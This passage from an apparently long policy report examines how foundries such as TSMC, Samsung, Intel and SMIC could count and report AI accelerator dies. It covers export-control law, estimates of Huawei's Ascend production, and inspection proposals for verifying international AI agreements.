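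The foundry can't measure TPP per package on its own, and a designer can lower it without changing the silicon. The H20's die, for example, is as large as the H100's but has less than a sixth of the official computing power. The safest unit for a count at the foundry is the area of good compute dies, listed by design and node. The packaging company and the designer can then supply the number of dies per package and the TPP. If either figure turns out to be wrong, the inspector can correct the conversion without recounting the silicon.

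## What could TSMC, Samsung and Intel report?

TSMC, Samsung and Intel could each report the area of good compute dies they make, by design and node, from records they already keep. The companies differ in whose chips they make, who packages them and which governments can demand the figures.

| | TSMC | Samsung | Intel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge sites | Taiwan, Arizona | South Korea, Texas | Arizona, Oregon, Ireland |
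| Main AI customers | NVIDIA, AMD, Broadcom (for Google), Amazon | Tesla, some Korean and Chinese designers | Few public ones; Microsoft and Amazon have announced designs |
| Designs its own chips? | No | Yes, mainly for phones | Yes, mainly CPUs |
| Packages in-house? | Yes, and uses OSATs | Yes, with its own memory | Yes, including dies from other foundries |
| What it publishes | Revenue by node and platform, total wafers | Revenue of its chip division, with no separate foundry figure | Foundry revenue, including internal sales |
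| Who can compel more | Taiwan, United States | South Korea, United States | United States, Ireland and the EU |

Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese company, made its first 2 nm prototypes in 2025 and aims for mass production in fiscal 2027. Until then, leaving it out of a count would make almost no difference.

### TSMC

TSMC's report would matter far more than Samsung's or Intel's because TSMC makes most of the world's AI dies. TSMC is also the simplest case because it designs no chips of its own, so nearly every production lot has an outside customer with its own record of the purchase.

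TSMC publishes more than its rivals, but its breakdown of revenue by platform doesn't separate accelerators from other chips, and its annual report doesn't name its largest customers. For 2024 it said only that one customer brought in 22% of revenue. NVIDIA and AMD compete but send their designs to the same fabs, so each has to trust TSMC not to reveal its plans to the other.

During the chip shortage in 2021, the US Commerce Department asked companies for their stocks, their order backlogs and their three largest customers for each product. TSMC replied, but said it had not disclosed any customer-specific data. A voluntary count would probably produce the same kind of answer, with totals but no customer names.

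TSMC's Arizona fabs would be the easiest for American inspectors to visit. The first makes 4 nm chips and was increasing its output by July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*). TSMC broke ground on a fifth fab there on December 4 (GeekRadar, 2026, *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab*) and has now committed $265 billion to the United States (James, 2026, *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona*).

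A report that covered only TSMC's Arizona site would miss most AI accelerator dies. NVIDIA presented its first Blackwell wafer from Arizona in October 2025, but its Rubin dies can't come from there before the second fab starts 3 nm production, planned for 2027. The site also makes many other chips. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) gives a figure of 100 million for Apple alone. If those were 100 mm² phone chips, with about 579 good dies per wafer, they would take about 14,000 wafers a month. TSMC's original plan for the site, in 2020, was for 20,000 a month. The comparison is rough because Apple's chips may be smaller and the fab may have grown.

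### Taiwan's law

Taiwan's government could require a report on the remaining dies, but its export law has been weaker than the American one. In June 2025 the government blacklisted Huawei and SMIC, so Taiwanese companies need permission to deal with them. Sending AI chips to other Chinese customers was not a crime, according to *Taiwan mulls curbs on AI chip exports to China* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by the Taipei Times. Prosecutors had to rely on other laws, and when they first detained alleged chip smugglers, in May 2026, the charge was falsifying documents.

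By June, officials were considering limits on sales to all customers in China, probably for chips above a certain computing power. They had not decided how far to follow the American rules. The Taipei Times describes leaders as uncomfortable about restricting the industry that has given Taiwan the world's fifth-largest stock market. In 2025 Taiwan restricted chip exports to South Africa in a dispute over its embassy there, but backed down after two days. Its foreign minister later said that Taiwan did not want to weaponize semiconductors.

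Officials also expected Beijing to react, and within days a Chinese government spokesperson said the reported plan would damage Taiwan's own chip industry, according to Xinhua's *Taiwan's DPP slammed for reported plan to tighten AI chip exports* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should review past U.S. export control listings* (2026) quotes a researcher in Taiwan who favored tighter controls and wanted the government to review companies that the United States had blacklisted before 2022, without automatically adopting every American listing.

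The government has since become firmer. In August prosecutors charged nine people, including one from NVIDIA and two from the server maker Super Micro, over exports of AI servers to China, according to SecurityWeek's *Taiwan Charges 9 Over Illegal AI Server Exports to China* (2026). In October the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, confirmed that Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced chips to its export-control list. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms* gives the maximum penalty as five years in prison and a fine of about $92,500. A server with eight B200s costs several times the fine, so the prison term is the stronger deterrent.

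The Liberty Times (2026) reported that Kung gave no start date. Legislators were still holding a hearing on the change in early November. Taiwan's Public Television Service (2026) reported from the hearing that the island's existing controls on exports to China covered 12 types of wafer-making equipment but no integrated circuits. Chuang (2026) reports in *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* that the economics ministry also plans to align its rules with the US Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology.

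None of these plans would make TSMC report how many dies it produces. An export licence covers only what leaves Taiwan, so it would miss dies in a Taiwanese die bank. The economics ministry could get closer with its monthly survey of factory output, which companies must answer by law. It could easily add a line for AI compute dies. But the law on official statistics keeps each company's answers confidential, and since TSMC makes nearly all of Taiwan's AI dies, even the national total would reveal its figure.

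### Samsung

Samsung makes far fewer AI dies, but it is gaining customers. *Push to make Tesla chips sees Samsung's Texas fab begin production early* (Farooqui, 2026) reports that Tesla has signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips from Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas, which started production ahead of schedule. In October, *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error* (Liang, 2026) described it as still uncertain whether the fab could achieve competitive yields and steady output. Possible orders from Broadcom depended on this. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) mentions reports that the AI developer Anthropic might also have Samsung make its chips.

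Samsung and TSMC will both make Tesla's AI5, a chip for self-driving systems, so neither foundry's report alone would cover every die. The two versions differ slightly because, according to Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, the companies "translate designs to physical form differently". Governments would also have to decide whether to count the AI5, since it is an AI chip but many of the dies will go into cars.

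An AI5 prototype carried the code "KR 2613", which Nam reads as Korea in the 13th week of 2026, although Samsung plans to make the chip in Texas. A useful report would therefore name the fab for each lot. The public learned the node and the site from a LinkedIn post by a Samsung engineer, who deleted it after the press noticed. Samsung declined to comment on its customers.

Samsung can also report on memory and packaging. If it makes an accelerator's compute dies and HBM and packages them together, it holds nearly every production record for that accelerator. But much of its HBM goes into accelerators whose compute dies come from TSMC, so Samsung would need to list memory, base dies and compute dies separately.

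South Korea's Foreign Trade Act requires permits for exports of strategic goods and lets officials demand documents from exporters. Another Korean law protects advanced chipmaking processes as "national core technology" and restricts their transfer abroad. A die count reveals little about a process, but yields for each node reveal more. In 2023 the US government asked applicants for chip subsidies to supply projected yields, and South Korea's government and chipmakers objected.

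The United States could still put a lot of pressure on Samsung. The Texas fab is under American jurisdiction, and Samsung's foundry needs US licences for some of its Chinese orders. Samsung's large memory fab in Xi'an, China, has also depended on annual US licences for American equipment since the start of 2026. But current US reporting rules wouldn't require Samsung to report the dies it makes for Tesla, because Tesla is on BIS's list of approved designers.

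### Intel

When Intel makes a processor for itself, it has no outside order to count, but it does have a similar internal record. Since 2024, Intel has kept separate accounts for its foundry, which charges the product divisions for wafers and for extra services such as rushing a batch through the fab.

Suppose Intel's server division asks for 1,000 wafers. The foundry creates an internal order and starts 40 lots. If 20 wafers break and the other 980 have 60 good dies each, wafer sort adds 58,800 dies to Intel's inventory. Packaging might take 40,000 of them that quarter, leaving 18,800 in the die bank. Intel hasn't sold any of these dies yet, so they don't appear in its sales records. An inspector should therefore count them from the wafer maps and inventory records.

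The main weakness of a report from Intel is that nobody outside Intel has bought the wafers, so no customer's records could confirm it. If TSMC told an inspector that it had made 58,800 dies for AMD, the inspector could check AMD's purchase records. For Intel, an inspector would still have some outside evidence, because auditors check Intel's inventory and dies shipped from its Irish fab to its packaging plants in Malaysia leave customs records.

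Almost all of Intel's foundry business is still internal. In the last quarter of 2025, its foundry lost $2.5 billion on revenue of about $4.5 billion, of which only about $220 million came from outside customers. Microsoft announced in 2024 that it would use 18A, Intel's newest process, and Amazon later chose it for a chip that connects AI servers. Intel's main 18A products so far are its own CPUs.

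Intel's fabs make few AI accelerator dies. TSMC makes the dies for Intel's Gaudi 3 accelerator and made the 16 compute dies in the Data Center GPU Max 1550, which Intel packaged. If both companies had reported those 16 dies, a world total would have counted them twice. Intel also sells packaging to outside customers and accepts dies from other foundries, so double counting could increase. The simplest rule is that the company that printed a die counts it, while the packaging company reports how many dies it received and from whom.

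The US government agreed in August 2025 to take a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion. Intel's announcement said the stake came without a board seat or "information rights", so the government would have to use the same legal powers to get a die count from Intel as from any other American company. In January 2024 the Commerce Department used one such power, the Defense Production Act, to make companies answer a survey about their use of older Chinese chips. Congress has to renew that law from time to time.

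### Would they report accurately?

The possible $1 billion penalty over the Sophgo dies is about 2% of TSMC's quarterly revenue. Losing access to the American market would hurt TSMC much more, because customers based in North America bring in about three quarters of its revenue and its fabs need American machines, parts and software. Samsung and Intel depend on the same suppliers. TSMC has also warned investors that it could face investigations and penalties if its business partners fail to get export licences, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China*.

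But penalties for false reports only help if foundries have a duty to report. The penalties could also discourage a foundry from looking closely at a suspicious design, because a note in its files that a die is probably an accelerator would be evidence against the foundry if the die later reached Huawei. Treating companies leniently when they correct their own reports would reduce this problem. BIS already reduces penalties for companies that voluntarily disclose export violations.

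A foundry's best reason to refuse is that production figures would help its customers' competitors. If AMD knew how many wafers NVIDIA had started in January, it could estimate how many accelerators NVIDIA would have for sale that summer and adjust its own prices and orders. Samsung also has reason to keep its yields secret, because they affect whether new customers will trust it with a design.

TSMC would also worry about who receives the data. In November 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors searched the homes of a former TSMC executive suspected of leaking trade secrets to Intel, according to Taipei Times. Intel said it had no reason to believe the allegations. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced an engineer from the equipment maker Tokyo Electron to ten years in prison for stealing TSMC's data. The US government's stake in Intel makes reporting more awkward, since TSMC and Samsung would be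 giving confidential figures to a shareholder in their competitor.

Taiwan also has a national interest in keeping these figures private. In 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, proposed splitting production of the chips America needs equally between the two countries, and Taiwan refused. A count by site would show exactly how far Arizona was behind Taiwan, which could lead to more pressure to move production. If the figures leaked, China would also learn which fabs American AI companies depend on most.

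These incentives make outright falsification seem less likely than a narrow report. A foundry can protect its customers without lying about its wafers by answering only the question it was asked, leaving doubtful designs out of the AI category and refusing to name customers. A rule would therefore need to define which dies belong in the report.

### What could a confidential report contain?

A public report can reveal roughly how many dies one customer ordered, even if it contains only totals. Suppose the foundries publish a combined total of 10 million AI dies for the year. The unpublished breakdown is 7 million for NVIDIA, 2 million for Google and 1 million for everyone else. (These numbers are invented.) Google can subtract its own 2 million and conclude that NVIDIA had at most 8 million, which is only 14% above the true figure. Statistical agencies often withhold a total when one contributor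 could estimate another's share this closely.

Separate totals for each foundry would be worse. If Tesla were Samsung's only large AI customer, Samsung's total would be close to Tesla's order. Publishing wafers and good dies together would also reveal the yield. If Samsung reported 10,000 wafers with room for 64 dies each, and 384,000 good dies, anyone could calculate that the yield was 60%. Outsiders now have to guess. Nam describes how news about Tesla's chip supported a market assumption that Samsung's 2 nm yield had passed 60%.

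A regulator could receive all of this information in confidence and publish a small part of it.

| Information | Confidential report | Public report |
|---|---|---|
| Good compute-die area | By design, node and fab, every quarter | World total by node, once a year |
| Wafers started and finished | By design | Not included |
| Yield and test bins | By design | Not included |
| Customer and ultimate parent | Named | Not included |
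| Packaging company and dies shipped to it | Named, with quantities | Not included |
| Engineering lots and die banks | Listed separately | Included in the total |
| Corrections to earlier reports | By design, with the reason | Revised total |

The confidential version could have identified the Sophgo problem earlier, because a regulator would have seen the size of Sophgo's orders. A public total would have shown only a slightly larger number for TSMC. The public version would still be useful to researchers, who currently have to estimate world production. Delaying it by a year would make it much less useful to competitors.

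US export-control law generally bars officials from publishing what companies submit under it. But officials can publish it if that serves the national interest, and congressional committees can request it, so TSMC may not be reassured. It might be better for TSMC to send the full report to Taiwan's economics ministry, which would give Washington totals by node and details of any design that either government has questioned. Samsung could report to Seoul in the same way. Washington would then have to rely on Taiwanese and Korean officials to notice another customer like Sophgo, unless the agreement also let it see the list of customers.

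## How well can SMIC's output be counted?

SMIC does not publish a count of its AI dies, so outsiders have to estimate it. Their estimates of Huawei's 2025 accelerator production range from 200,000 to about 800,000, and SMIC's die output is even more uncertain.

The United States put SMIC on its trade blacklist in December 2020, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. SMIC instead makes its 7 nm chips with ASML's older immersion machines, which Patel and colleagues consider "perfectly capable". These machines can't print the finest lines in one exposure, so SMIC prints each fine layer in several exposures with different masks. Each extra exposure slows production and lowers the yield, because it takes machine time and has to line up with the earlier ones.

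SMIC's main 7 nm process is N+2, and its newest one in mass production is N+3. Epoch AI puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process used for NVIDIA's Rubin. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes N+3 as a 7 nm-class process that is denser than its predecessors but much less energy-efficient than foreign rivals.

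Huawei is SMIC's main AI customer. Its Ascend accelerators are made on the same advanced lines as its Kirin phone processors and other companies' chips. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the capacity of these lines as a more immediate limit on China's AI chips than design skill.

### Fabs that a count of SMIC would miss

In early 2026 SMIC was the only Chinese foundry able to make 7 nm chips. Dawn's *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (2026), a Reuters story from March, reported that Huali, part of the Hua Hong group, was preparing its own 7 nm process with help from SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by Huawei. *US Orders Halt on Chip Equipment Shipments to China's No. 2 Chipmaker* reported that Huali planned to have capacity for a few thousand wafers a month by the end of the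 year. TrendForce noted that Huawei reportedly planned to move some of its AI chip production from SMIC to Huali.

Other fabs have closer ties to Huawei. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report about three plants that would supply the company, one due to start by the end of 2025 and two in 2026. At full capacity, their combined output could exceed that of SMIC's comparable lines at the time. Their ownership was unclear, and Huawei denied planning a fab of its own, but Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and runs such plants.

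TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) names two of the companies linked to Huawei. PengXinWei does research and pilot production, and Dongguan Guangmao is aiming for chips more advanced than 10 nm. DIGITIMES cites South Korean media reports that the whole network has seven companies with 11 fabs, although some of them make memory.

Reports up to the summer of 2026 don't establish how many advanced wafers any of these fabs was finishing. If together they made 10,000 wafers of Ascend dies a month, with about 143 dies on each wafer and a 30% yield, even a perfect count of SMIC's output would miss about 430,000 good dies a month.

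### From machines to accelerators

An estimate usually starts with the number of lithography machines. Suppose, in round numbers, that one immersion machine makes 4,000 exposures a day and a 7 nm wafer needs 40 of them. The machine can then support 100 wafers a day, or about 3,000 a month, and 15 machines can support 45,000 a month. If a wafer needs only 30 exposures, the same 15 machines can support 60,000. An outsider also has to guess how many machines are printing older products.

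Published capacity figures differ widely. Patel and colleagues gave what they called a conservative estimate of 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. But a Nikkei report that TrendForce relayed in February 2026 put China's total output at fewer than 20,000. The gap may partly reflect the difference between capacity and actual production.

The next step is to estimate the share of wafers that carry Ascend dies. Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to make 7,000 such wafers a month in 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. That is 16% of Patel and colleagues' capacity figure, or at least 35% of Nikkei's. A Chinese commentary, TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*, gives Huawei 43% of N+2 capacity, but it is a weak source because it equates that share with 15,000 wafers a month, which is only 21% of the 70,000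 it gives as SMIC's target.

The number of dies per wafer is easier to estimate. About 80 of the Ascend 910C's 665 mm² dies fit on a wafer. Epoch AI says the next model, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 mm², probably because smaller dies yield better at SMIC. The usual formula gives 143 of these smaller dies per wafer, or 137 with a 3 mm margin at the edge.

Yield is much harder to estimate. Morgan Stanley expected 30% by the end of 2025, and TechNode (2025) relayed a similar figure for the 910C from Mizuho, a Japanese securities company. Tom's Hardware gives about 20% for Cambricon, another Chinese designer that uses SMIC, while TMTPost puts SMIC's yield just above 50%. These sources don't always specify the die size or whether the figure includes packaging losses.

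Phone chips provide a rough check on yield. Epoch AI supposes, as an example, that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² Kirin dies work. Under the Poisson model, this implies 0.26 defects per cm², and the same process would yield 35% for a 400 mm² die and 18% for a 910C die. Salvaging partly defective dies could raise both figures.

The last steps are packaging the dies and adding memory. Estimates of the 910C's packaging yield range from 75% to 80%, and the smaller 950 might have a higher yield. HBM is scarce in China because the United States restricted its sale there in December 2024, and CXMT, China's main memory maker, is only starting to mass-produce it. Huawei therefore sells two versions of the 950. The 950PR probably uses slower, more plentiful memory, while the 950DT needs HBM or something close to it.

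In Epoch AI's model for 2026, Huawei has enough memory for 750,000 950PRs, 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM and 80,000 950DTs with smuggled HBM, or 1.07 million in total. The low case below assumes memory for half of the 950PRs and no smuggled HBM. The other rows are estimates of a year of 950 production at SMIC's 2026 capacity.

| Step | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced wafers a month | 20,000 | 60,000 | 3.0 |
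| Share used for Ascend dies | 15% | 40% | 2.7 |
| Dies per wafer | 137 | 143 | 1.04 |
| Die yield | 20% | 50% | 2.5 |
| **Good dies a year** | 1.0 million | 20.6 million | 21 |
| Packages that work | 75% | 90% | 1.2 |
| **Accelerators, if memory were unlimited** | 370,000 | 9.3 million | 25 |
| Accelerators that memory allows | 615,000 | 1.07 million | 1.7 |
| **Finished accelerators** | 370,000 | 1.07 million | 2.9 |

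Wafer capacity contributes most to the spread in estimates of good dies, followed by the share of that capacity used for Ascend and the yield. Capacity and share together determine the number of Ascend wafers, which could be from 36,000 to 288,000 a year.

The extremes overstate the uncertainty because they require every error to go in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range for accelerators with unlimited memory would be about sixfold, not 25-fold. The low case is also unlikely because it gives Huawei only 3,000 wafers a month, less than half of Morgan Stanley's figure for 2025. If SMIC had so little capacity, Huawei would probably get a larger share of it.

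The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) narrows the range of estimates for finished accelerators but not for dies, because SMIC can keep making dies for Huawei to store until memory arrives. Patel and colleagues forecast in September 2025 that HBM would limit Huawei to about 300,000 910Cs in 2026, but that it could make more than five million with enough HBM. Counting finished accelerators could therefore badly understate SMIC's die production.

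A forecast for a particular year also has to allow for slow production. Tom's Hardware reports that JP Morgan estimates an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of wafer processing to a finished package, compared with around three months for similar nodes at TSMC. Dies from a wafer that SMIC started in June 2026 would typically become finished accelerators in February 2027.

### Why published estimates disagree

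The lowest estimate for 2025 comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. He told Congress in June that Huawei could make "at or below 200,000" Ascend chips that year, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He did not publish a method. He also warned against a false sense of security, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025).

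Patel and colleagues rejected that figure because SMIC would need only a small part of its advanced capacity to make more than a million dies. They instead forecast 805,000 shipments from estimates of wafers, yields and memory stocks. The market research company IDC, which tracks sales, reported about 812,000 Huawei cards shipped in China that year, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*.

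Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports figures that people familiar with Huawei's plans gave Bloomberg, of up to 1 million dies for 2025 and about 1.6 million for 2026. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts that Chinese companies will ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, with Huawei supplying more than half.

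| Source | Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, US Commerce Department | 2025 | At most 200,000 | Production capacity |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Shipments, including those with TSMC dies |
| IDC | 2025 | About 812,000 | Cards shipped in China |
| Bloomberg's sources | 2025 | Up to 1 million | Dies |
| Bloomberg's sources | 2026 | 1.6 million | Dies |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Accelerators |
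| DIGITIMES | 2026 | More than 1.06 million | Shipments |

The 2025 estimates differ mainly because Kessler probably left out accelerators with TSMC dies. If Huawei's stock of TSMC dies matched the lower estimate, Huawei would have needed about 500,000 SMIC dies for its 2024 and 2025 shipments, enough for 200,000 910Cs at an 80% packaging yield. Kessler's number is therefore compatible with shipments of 800,000, although the close match may be a coincidence.

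Bloomberg's figures are numerically close to the others but represent much less hardware. Its 1.6 million dies for 2026 would make at most 800,000 two-die accelerators, about half of Epoch AI's figure. The figures include dies in inventory and rely on Huawei's internal yield estimates, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. In December 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could get as many as 1.2 million dies in that year's last quarter alone, more than Bloomberg's sources gave for the whole year.

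Patel and colleagues expected Ascend production to fall in 2026, while Epoch AI expects it to nearly double. Much of the difference comes from the 950PR, which uses slower memory and makes up half of the accelerators in Epoch AI's estimate. Patel and colleagues assumed that HBM would limit production and dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Epoch AI's estimate also includes 430,000 910Cs, which would use up Huawei's remaining foreign HBM.

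Agreement between estimates can be misleading too. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis figures for Chinese memory production, so their estimates are not fully independent. Epoch AI's 2026 median also matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends, but that is a company's target, not a measurement. IDC's 2025 figure better supports a total of about 800,000 because it comes from tracking sales.

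Estimates of computing power can differ even more. Feith (2026) cited an Institute for Progress estimate in Senate testimony that Huawei would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 NVIDIA B300s in 2026. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is equivalent to 880,000 H100s. A B300 has the computing power of roughly 2 to 3.5 H100s, depending on the number format, so Epoch AI's figure is equivalent to at least 250,000 B300s.

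### What other evidence adds

A teardown can show who made a die, how large it is and which process it used. TechInsights opened the Kirin 9030 in December 2025 and found an improved version of SMIC's technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *China’s Huawei, SMIC Make Progress With Chips, Report Finds* (2025). For Ascend chips, a teardown gives the die size needed to calculate dies per wafer and distinguishes TSMC dies from SMIC ones. It can't show how many dies were made, though teardowns of many chips from different months could show when Huawei switched from one foundry to the other.

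SMIC's revenue helps to bound estimates of its advanced wafer output. It was $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). At an assumed price of $10,000 per wafer, 60,000 advanced wafers a month would bring in $1.8 billion a quarter, or 56% of that revenue. This seems high for a foundry that also sells large quantities of older chips. At 20,000 wafers a month, the share would be a more believable 19%.

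The accounts don't narrow the figure much further. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) lists the categories in SMIC's second-quarter results:

| Application | Share of revenue, Q2 2026 |
|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 44% |
| Smartphones | 17% |
| Industrial and automotive | 17% |
| Computers and tablets | 16% |
| Connected devices and wearables | 7% |

None of these is an obvious place for data-center chips. If SMIC counted all its advanced wafers under smartphones and computers, the limit would be about 33,000 wafers a month at the same price, but SMIC might put accelerators under consumer electronics. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity that quarter. That figure combines old and new processes, and because SMIC raised prices, higher revenue doesn't always mean more wafers.

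Trade data on equipment can give early warning of new capacity, since machines arrive well before they produce wafers. Patel and colleagues put Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment at $7.3 billion in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. But a company can store a machine, use it for 28 nm chips or take it apart to copy it, and Huawei has bought some machines to copy. Import data also excludes Chinese-made tools.

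Satellite images are most useful for finding undeclared fabs. The Financial Times published images of a Shenzhen site reportedly meant for Huawei's 7 nm chips, according to Wccftech. Repeated images can show when construction ends and when power and gas equipment appears. They can't show which process a fab runs, and a finished building may be half empty while its owner waits for machines.

Combining these sources works better than relying on any one. If images show a new fab, import records show 15 immersion machines going to the same city, and a teardown later finds an unfamiliar 7 nm process, analysts can be fairly confident that a new producer exists, though they would still have to guess its yield.

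### What disclosure would settle, and why China might refuse

SMIC's records could replace most of these guesses. Its mask records and wafer maps would show how many good dies it made of each Ascend design, which could narrow the 21-fold range to a few percent if the records were not falsified. But they would leave out the dies Huawei got from TSMC and those made by Hua Hong and the fabs linked to Huawei.

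China has practical reasons to refuse to disclose SMIC's output. Accurate yields and die stocks would reveal which shortage was holding Huawei back, and the United States could target it with its next export controls. About a month after Reuters reported on Huali's 7 nm plans, the Commerce Department ordered American toolmakers to halt shipments to Hua Hong's advanced sites. No public evidence proves that the article caused the order, but other Chinese fabs have little reason to volunteer similar details. A full report would also name Huawei's suppliers, some of which may not yet be under sanctions.

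Chinese law is another obstacle. The Data Security Law of 2021 prohibits companies from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement agencies without official approval, so SMIC would need that approval before giving such data to American investigators.

China might be more willing if disclosure were mutual, judging from its conduct in arms control. It accepts inspections under the chemical weapons treaty, which applies the same rules to every member. But in 2020 it declined to join nuclear talks with the United States and Russia, saying its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. It could make the same argument about chips, since Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as NVIDIA in 2026.

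A mutual arrangement would therefore probably have to include NVIDIA's dies, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. That would be awkward, because Beijing doesn't accept Taiwan's government as a separate party to international agreements. A neutral body that received reports directly from the foundries might avoid the problem. China would also want a promise that nobody would use its figures to choose sanctions targets, but would find it hard to trust that promise while competing with the United States over the same chips.

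The United States could offer to relax its HBM restrictions in return for some disclosure. Beijing might accept, since Patel and colleagues report that it asked for looser restrictions during trade talks in 2025. But more HBM would let Huawei turn stored dies into accelerators, which is what the restrictions are meant to prevent. The offer also becomes less attractive as CXMT increases its own production. Ma quotes Chinese industry observers who consider the move to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens its controls or relaxes them.

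## How could an inspector check a foundry's declared count?

A foundry could falsify its records, so an inspector needs outside evidence to check its declared count. Most ideas for outside checks come from research on international AI agreements, which draws heavily on nuclear inspections.

### What the main proposals ask of fabs

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives the most detailed list of inspectors' duties. Baker imagines an agreement under which countries declare their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, and works through how they could cheat. If a fab reported too few chips, inspectors could catch it by putting their own counters on the machines, looking for undeclared purchases of materials, or watching what leaves the site. If it hid extra machines, they could compare the building with its declared floor plan and look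 for secret rooms. To find an undeclared fab, they would need satellite images, suppliers' sales records and short-notice visits to suspicious sites, known as challenge inspections.

Baker counts at least five "layers of defense" against a country that tries to acquire and use many undeclared chips, and tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable. Some of those layers are at data centers, not fabs. Baker presents the scheme to show that nuclear methods could be adapted, not to recommend a policy. A later paper by Baker and four colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), focuses on how known chips are used and on finding hidden data centers.

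Wasil and colleagues suggested estimating a fab's maximum output from its machines and floor area, and letting inspectors take sample chips partway through production. Inspectors could stay at the site permanently if an agreement required it. The researchers expect evaders to conceal manufacturing capacity. They think inspections give stronger assurance than satellites, but the host country has to agree to inspections and may find them invasive.

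In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, describe inspectors using cameras, interviews and inventory audits to check that a fab has the capacity it claims and isn't making or distributing chips without authorization. They rate this as highly feasible within a year. They give tracking raw materials and machine parts only a "medium" rating, estimate that it would take one to three years, and are unsure whether the materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. All these ratings assume strong political will. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says in-person inspections of data centers could start almost immediately, but that estimate isn't about fabs.

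The most demanding proposal, also by MIRI researchers, is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). An international technical body, the CTB, would coordinate monitoring of chips from fabrication to installation in a declared data center. (The body is called the ISIA in *Article VII*, a web version of the draft from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies.) Any plant where such monitoring wasn't feasible would have to stop making AI chips, and the agreement's council could cap yearly production. Scher and colleagues expect the supply chain to be "relatively easy to monitor" because it is so narrow, though they note China's growing chip industry as a caveat. They leave the definition of an AI chip and the monitoring methods to an annex still to be written.

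Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals, including the last three described here. Six track chip production, but only three include fab inspections. They consider tracking sufficient today because, if it failed, governments could halt production at the few existing plants. They assessed only technical feasibility, not the legal, commercial and sovereignty problems that a foundry would probably raise first.

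### Balancing the wafers

None of these proposals works through the arithmetic for a fab. Nuclear inspectors use a material balance, in which everything that entered a plant must have left it or still be there. For a fab, every wafer started must have been shipped or scrapped, or still be in process. Over a single quarter, the inspector also has to include the wafers that were already in process at the beginning:

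In process at start + started = shipped + scrapped + in process at end

"In process" includes finished wafers that are still on site. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Entry | Wafers |
|---|---|
| In process on 1 January | 100,000 |
| Started by 31 March | 90,000 |
| **To account for** | **190,000** |
| Shipped | 84,000 |
| Scrapped | 2,400 |
| In process on 31 March | 103,400 |
| **Accounted for** | **189,800** |
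| **Missing** | **200** |

The 200 missing wafers would fill eight lots and could hold 10,000 sellable accelerator dies, at 50 per wafer. In a plant that handles uranium as powder or liquid, small measurement errors make some difference between the recorded and measured amounts almost unavoidable. But wafers are separate objects with numbers marked on them, so the fab should be able to say which ones are missing. A technician may have thrown away some broken wafers without recording it, or a few lots may have moved to another line.

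The balance should cover every wafer in the fab, including those for phone chips. Otherwise, the foundry could exclude an accelerator lot from it by changing the lot's product code.

A dishonest foundry can still make the numbers balance. If it records neither the start nor the shipment of a 25-wafer lot, both sides of the equation are too low by 25 and no wafers appear to be missing. The inspector therefore needs evidence from outside the fab for each number.

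### Evidence for each number

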